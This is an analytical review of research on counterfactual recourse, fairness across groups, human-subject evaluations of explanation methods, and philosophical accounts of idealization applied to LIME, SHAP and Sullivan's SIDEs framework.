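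*The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* (Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven, 2023) argues that recourse can do harm even when people really improve. If a lender refuses 100 applicants who each have a 10% chance of repaying, it is wrong about 10 of them on average. Suppose counterfactual advice then moves them all to the decision boundary, where the best possible classifier is least certain and each applicant has a 50% chance of repaying. The lender is now wrong about 50 of them on average, whether it accepts or refuses them.

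| Effect of the changes | Chance of repaying | Lender's decision | Expected errors per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recourse | 10% | Refuse | 10 |
| Real improvement | 50% | Approve | 50 |
| Only the features change | 10% | Approve | 90 |

The theorem is that if a classifier already makes as few errors as possible, recourse to its boundary increases its error rate in both cases, however many people accept it. In experiments on simulated and real data, errors increased in a large majority of cases. Fokkema and colleagues conclude that recourse in its current form is not reliably beneficial and should not be widely adopted.

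Accuracy is a narrow basis for this conclusion. When the improvement is real, 50 of the 100 applicants can repay, up from 10. If a repaid loan earns the lender as much as a default costs it, the lender breaks even on these loans, just as it did by refusing them. The 50 who default are probably worse off than if the lender had refused them, but an error rate does not weigh that harm against the benefit to the 50 who repay. The case against recourse is much clearer when only the features change, because 90 people default and nobody has become more likely to repay.

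The lender could also advise people to make larger changes than they need to cross the boundary. To keep the errors at 10, those changes would have to raise these applicants' chance of repaying to 90%. Methods that aim for plausible counterfactuals do not ensure this, because they check whether similar people exist and not whether those people repay.

A lender that expects people to follow its advice may also change its rule in advance. If it expects applicants' features to change but not their likelihood of repaying, it can make the rule strict enough to cancel the effect of recourse. Its error rate is then the same as without recourse, but applicants have to make changes that benefit nobody. If it expects applicants to become more likely to repay, adjusting the rule can make recourse reduce errors. Fokkema and colleagues find an advantage in offering recourse only in this case.

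### Unequal recourse between groups

Two people can receive the same counterfactual and face different amounts of work. In the income-and-savings example, an applicant who saves half of every raise needs to earn 10 more, while an applicant with the same figures who spends every raise supporting relatives needs to earn 20 more. If the second situation is more common in one ethnic group, recourse is harder for that group even though the model gives the same decision to applicants with the same figures.

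In *Fair Recourse for All*, Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues (2026) distinguish individual from group fairness. Individual fairness requires similar people to receive similar counterfactuals. Group standards include equal effectiveness, which requires that different groups can gain approval equally well, and equal choice, which requires that they have a similar number of ways to gain it. The paper's method uses reinforcement learning to generate counterfactuals that meet individual and group standards together, and on three benchmark datasets it did so while preserving proximity and plausibility. Individual fairness is not always desirable, though, because under some models, giving everyone useful advice means giving some similar people sharply different advice.

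Counterfactuals can also hide unfairness. Mishra and colleagues describe an attack in which someone trains a model so that a tiny change in the input leads the search to a counterfactual that requires much less change. A dishonest lender could use this to give one group advice that is easier to follow than the advice it gives another.

Jabbari measured gaps in success between groups when one change had to satisfy 24 linear models. On Give Me Some Credit, the gap between people under 40 and older people fell from 36.7 to 19.6 percentage points when the budget rose from 5 to 10. On the criminal defendant data, the gap between women and men rose from 7.0 to 16.5 points when the budget rose from 1 to 2. The gaps were generally larger than when a change had to satisfy only one model, but many of the estimates were very uncertain.

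A larger budget could first widen the gap and then close it. Suppose refused men need a raise of 5 to change the decision and refused women need a raise of 15. If people can manage a raise of only 3, nobody succeeds and there is no gap. At 10, all the men succeed and none of the women do. At 20, everyone succeeds and the gap disappears. An audit that tests only one budget could therefore miss a large inequality.

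## Experiments with people

Researchers who propose new explanation methods seldom check whether people understand the explanations. *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 117 papers on counterfactual explanations and found user studies in 36. Only 25 tested the method they proposed, and only 7 compared it with another method.

Later surveys also found few human studies. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Smith and colleagues, 2025) found 18,254 papers with keywords about explainability or interpretability, of which 128 (0.7%) reported a human study. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) examined 617 papers mainly about explainability from three machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these, 77% proposed new methods, 56% claimed to test faithfulness, 11% gave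 a formal definition of their goal and 11% ran user studies. A language model classified the papers and agreed with the researchers in 22 of 25 spot checks. This 12% error rate makes both 11% figures rough, but it probably cannot explain why far fewer papers ran user studies than claimed to test faithfulness.

### A placebo for explanations

Any chart next to a prediction may make people more careful or more confident, so some experiments give one group a meaningless explanation. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) reports an experiment of this kind with 796 people recruited online. Each person made ten comparisons between two models that predicted Airbnb prices. They saw a bar chart of feature importance for each model and chose the one they thought would be more accurate in practice. One model had learned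 from New York listings and the other from Los Angeles listings. The researchers tested both on New York listings, so the New York model was the right answer.

The bars came from SHAP, from the weights of a ridge or lasso regression (two kinds of linear model), or from random numbers. The table shows how often people chose correctly.

| Explanation | 19 features | 8 more features added | Overall |
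|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 49.5% | 60.2% | 54.8% |
| Ridge weights | 55.1% | 46.7% | 50.9% |
| Lasso weights | 54.1% | 54.3% | 54.2% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% | 61.6% |

The random charts contained no information, yet people who saw them were right 60.2% of the time on the larger set of features, probably because the screen also showed each model's error on the example. Choosing the model with the lower error would have been right in five of the ten examples with the smaller set of features and six of the ten with the larger set, almost exactly matching the random group's scores. SHAP's 69.5% should therefore be compared with the random group's 60.2%, a gain of about 9 percentage points, rather than with the 50% expected from guessing.

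A ridge regression's weights are the model, so they are a completely faithful explanation of it, but on the larger set people did worse with them than with random bars. The comparison is imperfect because each kind of explanation came with its own pair of models.

### Faithfulness scores and usefulness

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, measured whether heatmaps teach people to predict a model. Participants studied five images with the model's answers and a heatmap for each. They then predicted its answers for seven new images without heatmaps, and went through the whole cycle three times. Usefulness after $K$ training images is

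$$\text{Utility-}K=\frac{P\bigl(\psi^{(K)}(x)=f(x)\bigr)}{P\bigl(\psi^{(0)}(x)=f(x)\bigr)},$$

where $f(x)$ is the model's answer, $\psi^{(K)}(x)$ is the prediction of someone who trained with explanations, and $\psi^{(0)}(x)$ is the prediction of someone who trained on the same images without them. A value above 1 means that the explanations helped. A placebo group saw maps of whatever was visually striking in each image, computed without the model.

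The study recruited 1,150 people for three tasks, with about 30 in each group after exclusions. One model used the background to distinguish huskies from wolves. Another sorted leaves from two plant families that laypeople find hard to tell apart, and a third often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The table gives usefulness over all three cycles, with results significantly better than no explanation in bold. Occlusion covers parts of an image and records the effect on the output.

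| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | **1.13** | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | **1.11** | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | **1.20** | **1.13** | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | **1.22** | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| GradCAM | **1.34** | 1.10 | 0.90 |

GradCAM raised average accuracy on huskies and wolves from about 62% to 82%, but no method helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that this is because a heatmap shows which regions of an image the model uses, but not which features it detects there. Knowing that a model relies on the ears is little help to someone who can't tell which ear shape it associates with kit foxes. Consistent with this, methods were less useful when the regions they highlighted looked alike in the two classes.

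Faithfulness, as measured by the deletion curve, did not predict usefulness, and the relationship was if anything slightly negative. Faithful explanations may be no more useful than unfaithful ones. But deletion scores are unreliable, so the experiment may only have shown that a poor measure of faithfulness does not predict usefulness. The methods also differ in how blurred or cluttered their maps look, which could affect people regardless of faithfulness.

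Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* by controlling how correct the explanations were. Their 200 participants saw irregular curves that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. A curve belonged to class A if it contained a planted peak and to class B if it contained a planted valley. Similar bumps occurred by chance all along the curve, so people needed a heatmap to find the planted one. The highlighted region overlapped the true one by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the participant's group, but the heatmaps otherwise looked the same. After 20 practice curves with feedback, participants predicted the AI's answers for 20 more, still with heatmaps.

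| Overlap with the true region | Correct predictions | People who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50%. People with the 70% and 55% heatmaps did much worse than people with perfect ones, so correctness clearly mattered. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, with a 95% confidence interval running from a loss of 15 points to a gain of 2. It is therefore unclear whether the modest differences in faithfulness between competing methods affect readers. The study also had no group without heatmaps, so it does not show whether a half-wrong heatmap is worse than none.

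Even with perfect heatmaps, only 23 of 51 people predicted at least 80% of the answers correctly, and many stayed near chance. People were also poor judges of their own understanding. Nobody in the 70% and 55% groups scored above 75%, yet 40% and 37% of them, respectively, said they understood how the AI worked. In the group with perfect heatmaps, 59% said so.

### Why good predictions do not establish faithfulness

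An experiment with random assignment and a placebo group can show that an explanation helps a certain kind of person do a certain task, but not that the explanation is true of the model, because participants' answers depend only on the cases, outputs and explanations they see. Suppose again that the model is $f=x_1$ and that $x_2$ is always an exact copy of $x_1$. People who are wrongly told that the model uses $x_2$ will still predict its output perfectly in every real case, so adding participants would not reveal the mistake.

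An explanation can also help people predict the model's answer by simply revealing it. If a heatmap were always red on the left for "wolf" and on the right for "husky", people could read off the answer without learning anything about how the model reached it. For this reason, Colin and colleagues hid the heatmaps during their tests. Baer and colleagues kept them on screen but placed the planted feature at random, so that its position gave no clue to the class.

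People can predict well from a good explanation and still misunderstand the model. Of the 23 people who predicted accurately with perfect heatmaps, 12 named the right pattern, 9 named a wrong one and 2 named none, though some may have found the pattern hard to put into words. Poor predictions don't necessarily mean that an explanation is inaccurate either, since people could not use the ridge weights even though the weights were exact.

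These tasks also test only some of the uses of explanations. Participants predicted a model's answers or chose between models, but none had to contest a decision about themselves. The closest evidence on finding faults comes from Adebayo and colleagues' experiment with planted signals, in which explanations made people only slightly more cautious.

### Counterfactuals in use

Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, compared counterfactual explanations with causal ones. Their 127 participants judged whether a simulated app would rate people as over the legal alcohol limit for driving. After each of 40 practice cases, one group read a counterfactual explanation, such as that John would have been under the limit with three units instead of four. Another group read a causal explanation, such as that John was over the limit because he drank four units. The control group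 read only that he was over the limit. All groups then judged 40 new cases without feedback or explanations.

| Group | Correct predictions | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Control | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group got about four more of the 80 cases right than the control group, a small but statistically significant gain. It did not predict significantly better than the causal group, but it was clearly more satisfied and more trusting. Trust ratings would therefore have exaggerated the advantage of counterfactuals over causal explanations.

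The type of feature mattered more. Between the practice and test cases, people improved on gender and on whether the stomach was full or empty, but not on weight, units of alcohol or drinking time. Warren and colleagues point out that methods for generating counterfactuals treat categories and quantities alike, and suggest that people may find it easier to follow advice to move a credit score from "bad" to "good" than from 3.4 to 4.6. This is reasonable, but all three groups improved by similar amounts, so the improvement may be due more to learning from few possible values than to the explanations.

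Newer experiments have produced mixed results. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) found that participants in a loan task understood counterfactual explanations less well than feature-based ones. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), Röber, Goedhart and colleagues asked 236 people to estimate house prices with an AI's help. Participants received no explanation, feature-importance scores, a single counterfactual, or an "interval" counterfactual that gave a range of values for each feature.

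Only the interval group estimated prices significantly better than the group with no explanation. It also left the decision to the AI more often, although this difference disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten features. Röber and colleagues' conclusion that interval explanations are superior is too strong, because the interval group's estimates were not significantly better than those of the other two explanation groups. No group got better at predicting the AI's output. Since participants could see the AI's prediction while estimating the price, the interval group may have done well by staying closer to it, which requires trusting the AI but not understanding it.

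### Is the nearest counterfactual the best one?

Most search methods minimise distance on the assumption that people find near counterfactuals more plausible. Keane and colleagues found no direct evidence for this, and knew of no user study that had established which distance measure matches people's own sense of closeness. A house with 2.312 rooms is very close to one with two rooms, but it makes no sense as an explanation. In a series of studies from the University of Ulm, people preferred counterfactuals that changed two or three features to sparser ones that changed only one.

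*Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022) reports an experiment in which participants fed imaginary aliens a mixture of five plants and tried to make the herd grow. The game had 12 rounds, and after every second round participants saw a counterfactual, a mixture that would have worked better. One group saw the nearest better mixture, and the other saw only mixtures from the training data. The group shown the nearest mixtures raised larger herds, with significant differences in the last two rounds, although the researchers had expected mixtures from the training data to be more helpful.

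The result comes from 74 people. The researchers excluded 10 of the 50 in the nearest group and 16 of the 50 in the other for careless answers or similar problems. The result also does little to answer Keane and colleagues, because nobody knows what aliens normally eat, and so no mixture could seem absurd the way 2.312 rooms does.

Proximity only partly predicts which counterfactual people prefer. In a pilot study with 20 people, *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) found that participants' preferences matched the counterfactual favoured by proximity in 63.81% of cases. After a two-day study in which 41 people faced realistic credit applications, the researchers built a two-stage model that included personal costs for each change. It predicted preferences with 84.37% accuracy.

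Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, tested seven common measures, including proximity, sparsity and closeness to real cases. They asked 167 people to rate 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease for qualities such as plausibility and sufficient detail. Across all 85, six of the measures barely correlated with the combined rating (less than 0.1 in absolute value). The seventh, which compares a counterfactual's distance to the desired class with its distance to other classes, had a correlation of 0.31. Several measures had moderate or strong negative correlations with the ratings for mushrooms, several had positive correlations for obesity, and none had a significant correlation for heart disease. Combining the measures did not reliably predict the ratings either.

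With 25 to 30 counterfactuals per dataset, the study could reliably detect only large effects. It is also uncertain what people preferred. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred fewer changes for mushrooms, because ratings fell as the number of changes rose. But on their published scale 1 is the best rating and 4 the worst, so unless they reversed it before the analysis, the result means that people preferred more changes. The overall correlations are weak whichever way the scale runs.

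### More methods or better tests

Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that researchers should prioritize definitions, goals and evaluation over new methods. They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanations in a project. Eighteen had chosen a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and ten because rigorous research supported it. Fifteen compared explanations with expert knowledge, four ran user studies, and eight either did not check faithfulness or assumed it. The two most common difficulties were not knowing how to check an explanation's quality, which had 15 mentions, and explaining the results to end users.

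Even so, 26 of the 34 said that the methods had helped moderately or significantly. This is weak evidence that the methods helped, because people often could not check the explanations. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, ratings tracked people's actual accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct.

Moshkovitz and colleagues consider three objections to their position. The first is that many current methods are too flawed to build on, so researchers should discard them and explore new ones. They reply that by foundations they mean goals and tests that future methods will have to meet, not theorems about existing methods. The second is that new methods bring quick practical gains. They answer that clear principles will prevent wasted effort in the long run. The third is that deep learning produced working methods long before anyone had a theory of them. They reply that deep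 learning had a clear measure of progress, because predictions visibly improved, whereas research on explanations has none.

This last reply is convincing for explanations in general, but less so for particular tasks. The jump from 62% to 82% on huskies and wolves is a measurable gain like those deep learning had, even though the same method did not help with the foxes. Such measurements also need not slow the development of methods much, since Colin and colleagues estimate that testing one more method on one of their tasks costs about 50 dollars.

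## When a distorted explanation is acceptable

A partly wrong explanation can still be of some use. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, people with slightly inaccurate heatmaps still predicted the AI's answers better than chance. Every method of explaining a black-box model leaves out or distorts something about the model. Some critics therefore want to stop using black-box models for important decisions. Some philosophers of science disagree because successful scientific theories also distort their subjects, and these philosophers have tried to work out which distortions are harmless.

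### Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that explanations of black boxes must be wrong, because an explanation that matched the model perfectly would be equivalent to it, and nobody would need the original. A simpler explanation must therefore differ from the model somewhere. If a simple model agrees with a black box in 90% of cases, one explanation in ten is wrong, and Rudin concludes that people cannot trust the explanations or the black box.

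Her second argument applies even when the outputs agree. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal history but not race. Because both correlate with race, a simple model that uses race could reproduce most of the predictions. Its explanation would be that a defendant is likely to be arrested because he is black, which is false of the original model. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake about COMPAS, a proprietary risk score used in American courts. ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin would call such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

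The second argument is stronger. The first assumes that an explanation must replace the whole model, but a statement can be incomplete without being false. "The lender would approve an income of 40 and a debt of 10" is exactly true of the lender in the earlier example, though it describes only a small part of the model. Anyone who can run the black box can also check whether a simple model gives the same output for the case being explained. That check would not reveal the false claim about race, because the two models agree on the output and differ only in their reasons.

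An incomplete explanation can be useless even if it is accurate. Rudin shows two heatmaps for a photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. They may correctly show which parts of the image the network uses, but they do not show why it ranks one label above the other.

### What the ideal gas law leaves out

Physicists knowingly use false assumptions. The ideal gas law, $PV=NkT$, relates the pressure $P$, volume $V$ and temperature $T$ of a gas with $N$ particles, where $k$ is a constant. A common derivation assumes that the particles do not interact, although they do. Sullivan and Khalifa (2019), in *Idealizations and Understanding*, set out why this does no harm. Without interactions, the space available to each particle is proportional to $V$, so the sum over all states of the gas, $Z$, is proportional to $V^N$.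 The pressure is then

$$P=kT\,\frac{d\ln Z}{dV}=\frac{NkT}{V}.$$

A more accurate derivation keeps the interactions and adds correction terms:

$$\frac{PV}{NkT}=1+\frac{B}{V}+\frac{C}{V^2}+\frac{D}{V^3}+\dots$$

Here $B$ comes from interactions between pairs of particles, $C$ from interactions between triplets, and so on. Doubling the volume halves the first correction and quarters the second. The corrections almost vanish in a thin, hot gas, so the ideal gas law follows without the false assumption. Physicists use other equations for highly compressed gases, where the corrections matter.

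The assumption of no interactions is an idealization, an intentional distortion that serves a purpose. The philosopher Michael Strevens, whose view is known as minimalist idealization, has proposed a test for harmless idealizations. It starts with a set of causes that together entail the event and removes any that aren't needed to entail it. The causes that remain are the difference-makers, and an explanation may distort only the causes that were removed. According to *Depth*, a summary of Strevens's book in The Montreal Review, collisions between particles influence a gas but make no difference to whether it obeys Boyle's law, which relates its pressure to its volume. Setting collisions to zero also makes it clearer to a physicist that they don't matter here than leaving them out would. Philosophers call this "flagging".

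Sullivan and Khalifa argue that the falsehood itself adds only convenience. If the interactions had not dropped out of the accurate derivation, the idealized one would have wrongly implied that they were irrelevant. The same applies to explanations of models. When LIME greys out part of a photograph, it indicates that this part made no important difference. A physicist can use the longer equation to confirm that the interactions are irrelevant, but someone who sees only the LIME picture cannot confirm that the greyed-out part is.

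### LIME as an idealized model

In 2022 the philosopher Will Fleisher used this view of science to defend methods such as LIME. In reply to critics like Rudin, he argued that an explanation can help people understand a black box even if it computes something different and sometimes disagrees with it. He said LIME shares three benefits with idealized scientific models. It simplifies, because people can follow a short linear formula but not a deep network. It flags irrelevant features by giving them a weight of zero. And it focuses on one pattern, the effect of fairly small changes to the input, which is often what a loan applicant wants to know.

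The third benefit fits poorly with Strevens's test. LIME may leave out a feature because small changes to it have no effect, even though a large change would reverse the decision. In that case, LIME omits a real difference-maker. The omission may be reasonable if nobody could make the large change, but then the reader's interests justify it, not the feature's irrelevance.

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, accepts that distortion is not a fault in itself, but objects that Fleisher does not ask whether particular methods succeed. LIME is meant to find the difference-makers, but it may miss them. She contrasts the ideal gas law with a model that the Dutch health institute RIVM built in 2021 to track nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the model tracked nitrogen from roads for only 5 kilometres, but nitrogen from farms much farther. The institute later dropped this simplification because it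 put too much of the blame on farms. People were using the model to compare polluters, and the distortion affected that comparison.

### Sullivan's framework

SIDEs ("separating idealization from deceptive explanations") is a sequence of stages for deciding whether a distortion is acceptable. The right-hand column applies the stages to the refused loan applicant.

| Stage | What the researcher has to settle | Loan example |
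|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the explanation is for in this setting | Help the applicant get approved |
| Practice | What kind of distortion the method uses, and what justifies it | Leave out whatever makes no difference |
| Ideals | Which values govern that practice | Simplicity, and naming the difference-makers |
| Rules | Which test puts the ideals into measurable form | The refusal must survive the removal of everything left out |
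| Presentation to users | Whether readers understand the purpose and the limits | A letter that makes clear what the applicant can conclude |

An idealization succeeds if it meets the standard at every stage and the stages fit together. Many failures begin with a vague purpose. Ribeiro and colleagues designed LIME to help users trust a model, but trust can mean different things, so an explanation that serves one user may fail another. For example, a patient may trust a doctor's diagnosis without understanding it, while an engineer may refuse to trust a model until its reasoning is clear.

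Sullivan also separates questions about the model from questions about the world, and an explanation can be accurate about the first but wrong about the second. Questions about the model concern how the explanation simplifies the black box, for example whether debt really affected its output. Questions about the world concern how the model's features relate to reality, for example whether paying off a debt would leave the applicant's income unchanged.

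### The rules called map, elimination and prob

Sullivan offers three possible rules for minimalist idealization. Let $b$ be the black box and $e$ the explanation model. The first rule, map, requires them to give the same output for every input:

$$\forall x\quad b(x)=e(x).$$

The second, elimination, follows Strevens's test more closely. Let $X$ be the full set of input features and $I_e$ the set that the explanation treats as irrelevant. Removing any group $Y$ of those features must leave the black box's decision unchanged:

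$$\forall Y\subset I_e\quad b(X-Y)=b(X).$$

The third, prob, weakens either of the others by requiring only that it hold with a probability above some threshold $t$:

$$\forall x\quad P(\mathrm{rule}(x))>t.$$

Sullivan finds that LIME and SHAP do not satisfy map. She cites a 2019 test by Lakkaraju and colleagues in which the best method approached 85% agreement with the black box and LIME often did worse. She adds that satisfying map would not be enough, because an explanation can reproduce every output while attributing them to the wrong features, as in Rudin's example about race. A prob threshold of 0.8 may be too weak to show what caused a particular decision, although it could be good enough for finding bugs. Her evidence on elimination is indirect. In Slack and colleagues' attack, both methods missed the model's most important feature, so they do not reliably satisfy the rule. She concludes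 that both methods risk distorting things that do make a difference.

Whether LIME and SHAP satisfy map depends on what $e(x)$ means, because both methods produce a new explanation for each input. If $e(x)$ is the average output plus the sum of SHAP's scores for $x$, then exact SHAP values satisfy map for every input, because they are complete. If $e$ has to be one simple model for all inputs, a local explanation fails because it isn't meant to apply to all of them. Neither result is much evidence of whether the scores mislead.

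If the model and the explanation method always give the same result for the same input, the probability that a rule holds for a given applicant is either 1 or 0. The natural reading of prob is therefore the share of cases in which the rule holds. At 85% agreement, the explanation contradicts the decision for about one applicant in seven, and its accuracy for the others doesn't help those applicants.

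### The loan refusal under elimination

The lender in the original example requires an income of at least 40 and a debt of at most 10, and the applicant has an income of 30 and a debt of 15. Suppose the explanation is "income", which treats debt as irrelevant. It passes elimination for the same reason that it had a perfect sufficiency score, which is that the lender would also refuse an applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 5. But if the applicant reads this explanation, raises their income to 40 and reapplies with the same debt, the lender will refuse them again.

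The opposite error occurs with a lender that approves anyone who meets either condition. The table compares elimination with a different test, which replaces the features named in the explanation with the reference customer's values (50 for income, 5 for debt) and checks whether this reverses the refusal.

| Lender requires | Explanation | Passes elimination | Changing the named features reverses the refusal |
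|---|---|---|---|
| Both conditions | Income | Yes | No |
| Both conditions | Income and debt | Yes | Yes |
| Either condition | Income | No | Yes |
| Either condition | Income and debt | Yes | Yes |

Elimination accepts "income" where a higher income would not get an applicant approved, and rejects it where a higher income alone would. It also doesn't favour the fuller explanation, "income and debt", which passes only because no features are left to remove. Any explanation that lists every feature passes for the same reason. Sullivan's ideal of simplicity rules out such lists, but with the first lender it would also rule out "income and debt", since "income" alone passes with fewer features.

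Philosophers know this difficulty from cases in which either of two causes is enough for an effect. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Billy breaks a bottle with a stone, and Suzy's stone would have broken it if his had not. If we drop Billy's throw from the story and keep Suzy's, the story may still entail that the bottle breaks, so the test could discard the real cause. Similarly, if a lender's software checks income first and stops after a failure, it never reads this applicant's debt, but "debt" passes elimination just as "income" does.

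The explanation "income" is true if it means that the applicant's low income was enough for a refusal. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) similarly argues that, when an autonomous system fails, sufficient explanations suit an engineer who wants to reproduce the failure, while necessary explanations suit one who wants to avoid or repair it. The applicant wants to avoid another refusal, so a necessary explanation would suit them better.

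Sullivan's wider framework can expose the mistake that elimination misses. If the explanation is meant to help the applicant get approved, a rule that tests whether income was enough for refusal does not serve that purpose. The lender can change the rule or reword the explanation as "your income alone would have led us to refuse you". But the framework helps only someone who has already noticed that elimination tests sufficiency. Sullivan presents elimination as a way of finding difference-makers, but in this case the refusal does not depend on income alone.

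### Whether anyone had tested elimination

Sullivan overlooks at least two closely related methods when she writes that she knew of no experimental test that captures elimination. For a yes-or-no decision, the sufficiency score from 2020 applies elimination once, removing everything irrelevant together. The minimal sufficient sets that Huang and Marques-Silva used in 2023 go further, because they allow the other features to take any values.

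Elimination is stricter than the sufficiency score, though, because it covers every group of irrelevant features. Suppose a model approves an application only if two yes-or-no records agree. The applicant has "yes" in both, the reference customer has "no" in both, and an explanation wrongly treats both records as irrelevant. Replacing both of the applicant's values with the reference customer's leaves the records in agreement, so the sufficiency score is perfect. Replacing just one makes them disagree and reverses the decision. Checking every group takes many runs of the model, since 20 omitted features form 1,048,575 groups. No standard score checks them all, so Sullivan may be right in a narrow sense.

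Before testing LIME or SHAP this way, the tester also has to decide which features count as irrelevant in the explanation. This is easy for LIME when the number of features is capped. SHAP gives most features some small score, so the tester has to choose a cut-off. With a cut-off of zero, almost no features count as irrelevant, so SHAP passes almost automatically.

Spieker and colleagues have since run a looser test of this kind. They shifted features with scores near zero and checked whether the prediction or the explanation changed. SHAP and LIME failed this test in 26% to 33% of cases. A changed explanation also counted as a failure, so these figures do not measure elimination exactly, but they are more direct evidence than the attacks Sullivan cites.

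### What it means to remove a feature

Sullivan never defines $X-Y$, the input without some of its features, so elimination has the same problem of choosing replacement values. For the lender that approves anyone who meets either condition, the explanation "income" fails if the tester replaces the debt of 15 with 5, because the lender then approves. If the tester instead uses 12, perhaps because it is the average debt, the lender still refuses and the explanation passes.

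Even when a test averages over real cases, a distorted explanation can still pass. If the model is $f=x_1$ and $x_2$ is always a copy of $x_1$, an explanation that names only $x_2$ passes under conditional removal, even though the model never uses $x_2$. Rudin's concern about race is a less extreme version of this case.

Strevens's own test avoids the problem because he removes a statement from an argument, not a number from an input, and debt can be left out of an argument without being given another value. The closest equivalent for a model is to require that the decision follow from the named features whatever values the others take, which is how logicians define a sufficient set. That definition needs no replacement value, but someone must still decide which inputs count as possible. It would not help the applicant either, because "income" is a sufficient set by that definition.

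### Counterfactuals, and recourse as a recommendation

Sullivan argues that choosing one counterfactual from many can distort, because it implies that the chosen one is the relevant one. This is a reply to defenders of counterfactuals, who sometimes argue that these explanations cannot be false because they come from the model itself. Whether the choice distorts depends on which of Wachter and colleagues' purposes the counterfactual serves.

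A counterfactual meant to help someone understand the model may leave out that changing a job also changes income, because the explanation only has to match the model, which may leave this out too. The same omission can make recourse advice wrong, because the applicant has to act in the world. Sullivan therefore thinks that recourse requires a causal model, though it can be simplified. She cites a survey by Karimi and colleagues which found that most work on recourse did not even aim for one, and she counts this as idealization failure. She considers the version of causal recourse that averages over many possible equations a possible success, and she would describe its standard as prob applied to a causal model.

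She finds another mismatch in how researchers test recourse. In several studies, they checked whether users understood the model's decision boundary as well as they would with LIME. But a person can follow good advice without understanding the boundary, so researchers should first ask whether people find the advice feasible.

Sullivan and Philippe Verreault-Julien suggested in 2022 that recourse should be treated as a recommendation. The biggest reason for a decision may be something the person cannot change. In Wachter and colleagues' experiment with law students, the network's prediction depended on race, but advising a student to change race would be useless. A recommendation may leave race out and suggest preparing for the entrance exam. On Sullivan's account, this omission is legitimate as long as the student knows that the recommendation is advice and not the reason for the prediction.

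This division is sensible, but calling the message a recommendation does not protect the student from discrimination. If the school sends only the recommendation, the student never learns that race affected the prediction and has no grounds to contest it. The school therefore has to send an explanation with the recommendation. American law already has a similar requirement for lenders, who must state the principal reasons for refusing a loan, whatever advice they add. A single message can sometimes both explain and recommend, but Sullivan thinks this is unlikely when the main difference-maker is something a person cannot change.

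### Using several methods together

Sullivan suggests that a method that fails the minimalist standard may still meet another. Chemists use both valence-bond and molecular-orbital models to describe molecules, although the two make incompatible assumptions, because each captures something the other misses. Philosophers call this multiple-model idealization. LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals could be used together in the same way, with less demanding rules for each because no single method would have to explain everything. A combination is also harder to manipulate. Slack and colleagues' attack on LIME did not work on SHAP, although their attack on SHAP also affected LIME.

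Combining three explanations works well for the applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 15. The Shapley values of −1/2 each show that both figures contributed to the refusal, and the counterfactual (40, 10) shows how far each has to move. Adding that either figure alone would have led to refusal makes clear that changing only one is not enough. The combination works because each explanation gives different information and the reader knows what each one means.

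Using several methods requires a rule for combining them when they seem to answer the same question differently, and Sullivan does not offer one. Agreement between methods does not show that they are right, since they can share a fault. Sullivan cites evidence that several explanations at once can confuse and overload people, so she thinks using several may suit only engineers who audit models. Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) are more optimistic in *Why do explanations fail?*, citing an earlier study by Bove in which combining counterfactuals with overall feature importance helped users understand.

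Scientific models can also fail Strevens's test and still explain. *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* argues that some models do so even though they misrepresent the difference-makers, because very different systems can show the same large-scale behaviour. In principle, someone could defend a simple explanation of a neural network on these grounds, but they would have to show that the network and the simple model belong to a group of systems that share the behaviour for a reason. Matching outputs on some test cases would not be enough. Sullivan similarly warns that anyone who defends a method by proposing a new kind of idealization must also justify that kind of idealization.

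### Kinds of failure and deception

Bove and colleagues sort failures by where they arise. In the system, an explanation may misdescribe the model, the model's prediction may be wrong, or explanations may contradict each other within one message, between similar cases or between methods. Other failures arise when people use an explanation that has no technical fault. It may come in a form that does not answer their question, it may conflict with what they already know, or it may trigger a bias, such as a tendency to find longer explanations more plausible.

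In this scheme, the applicant who is told "income" has probably received the wrong form of explanation. The statement is true, but the applicant wanted to know what to change. Bove and colleagues blame such mismatches on designers who did not consider users' needs. That seems right here, because the lender could easily have worded the letter differently.

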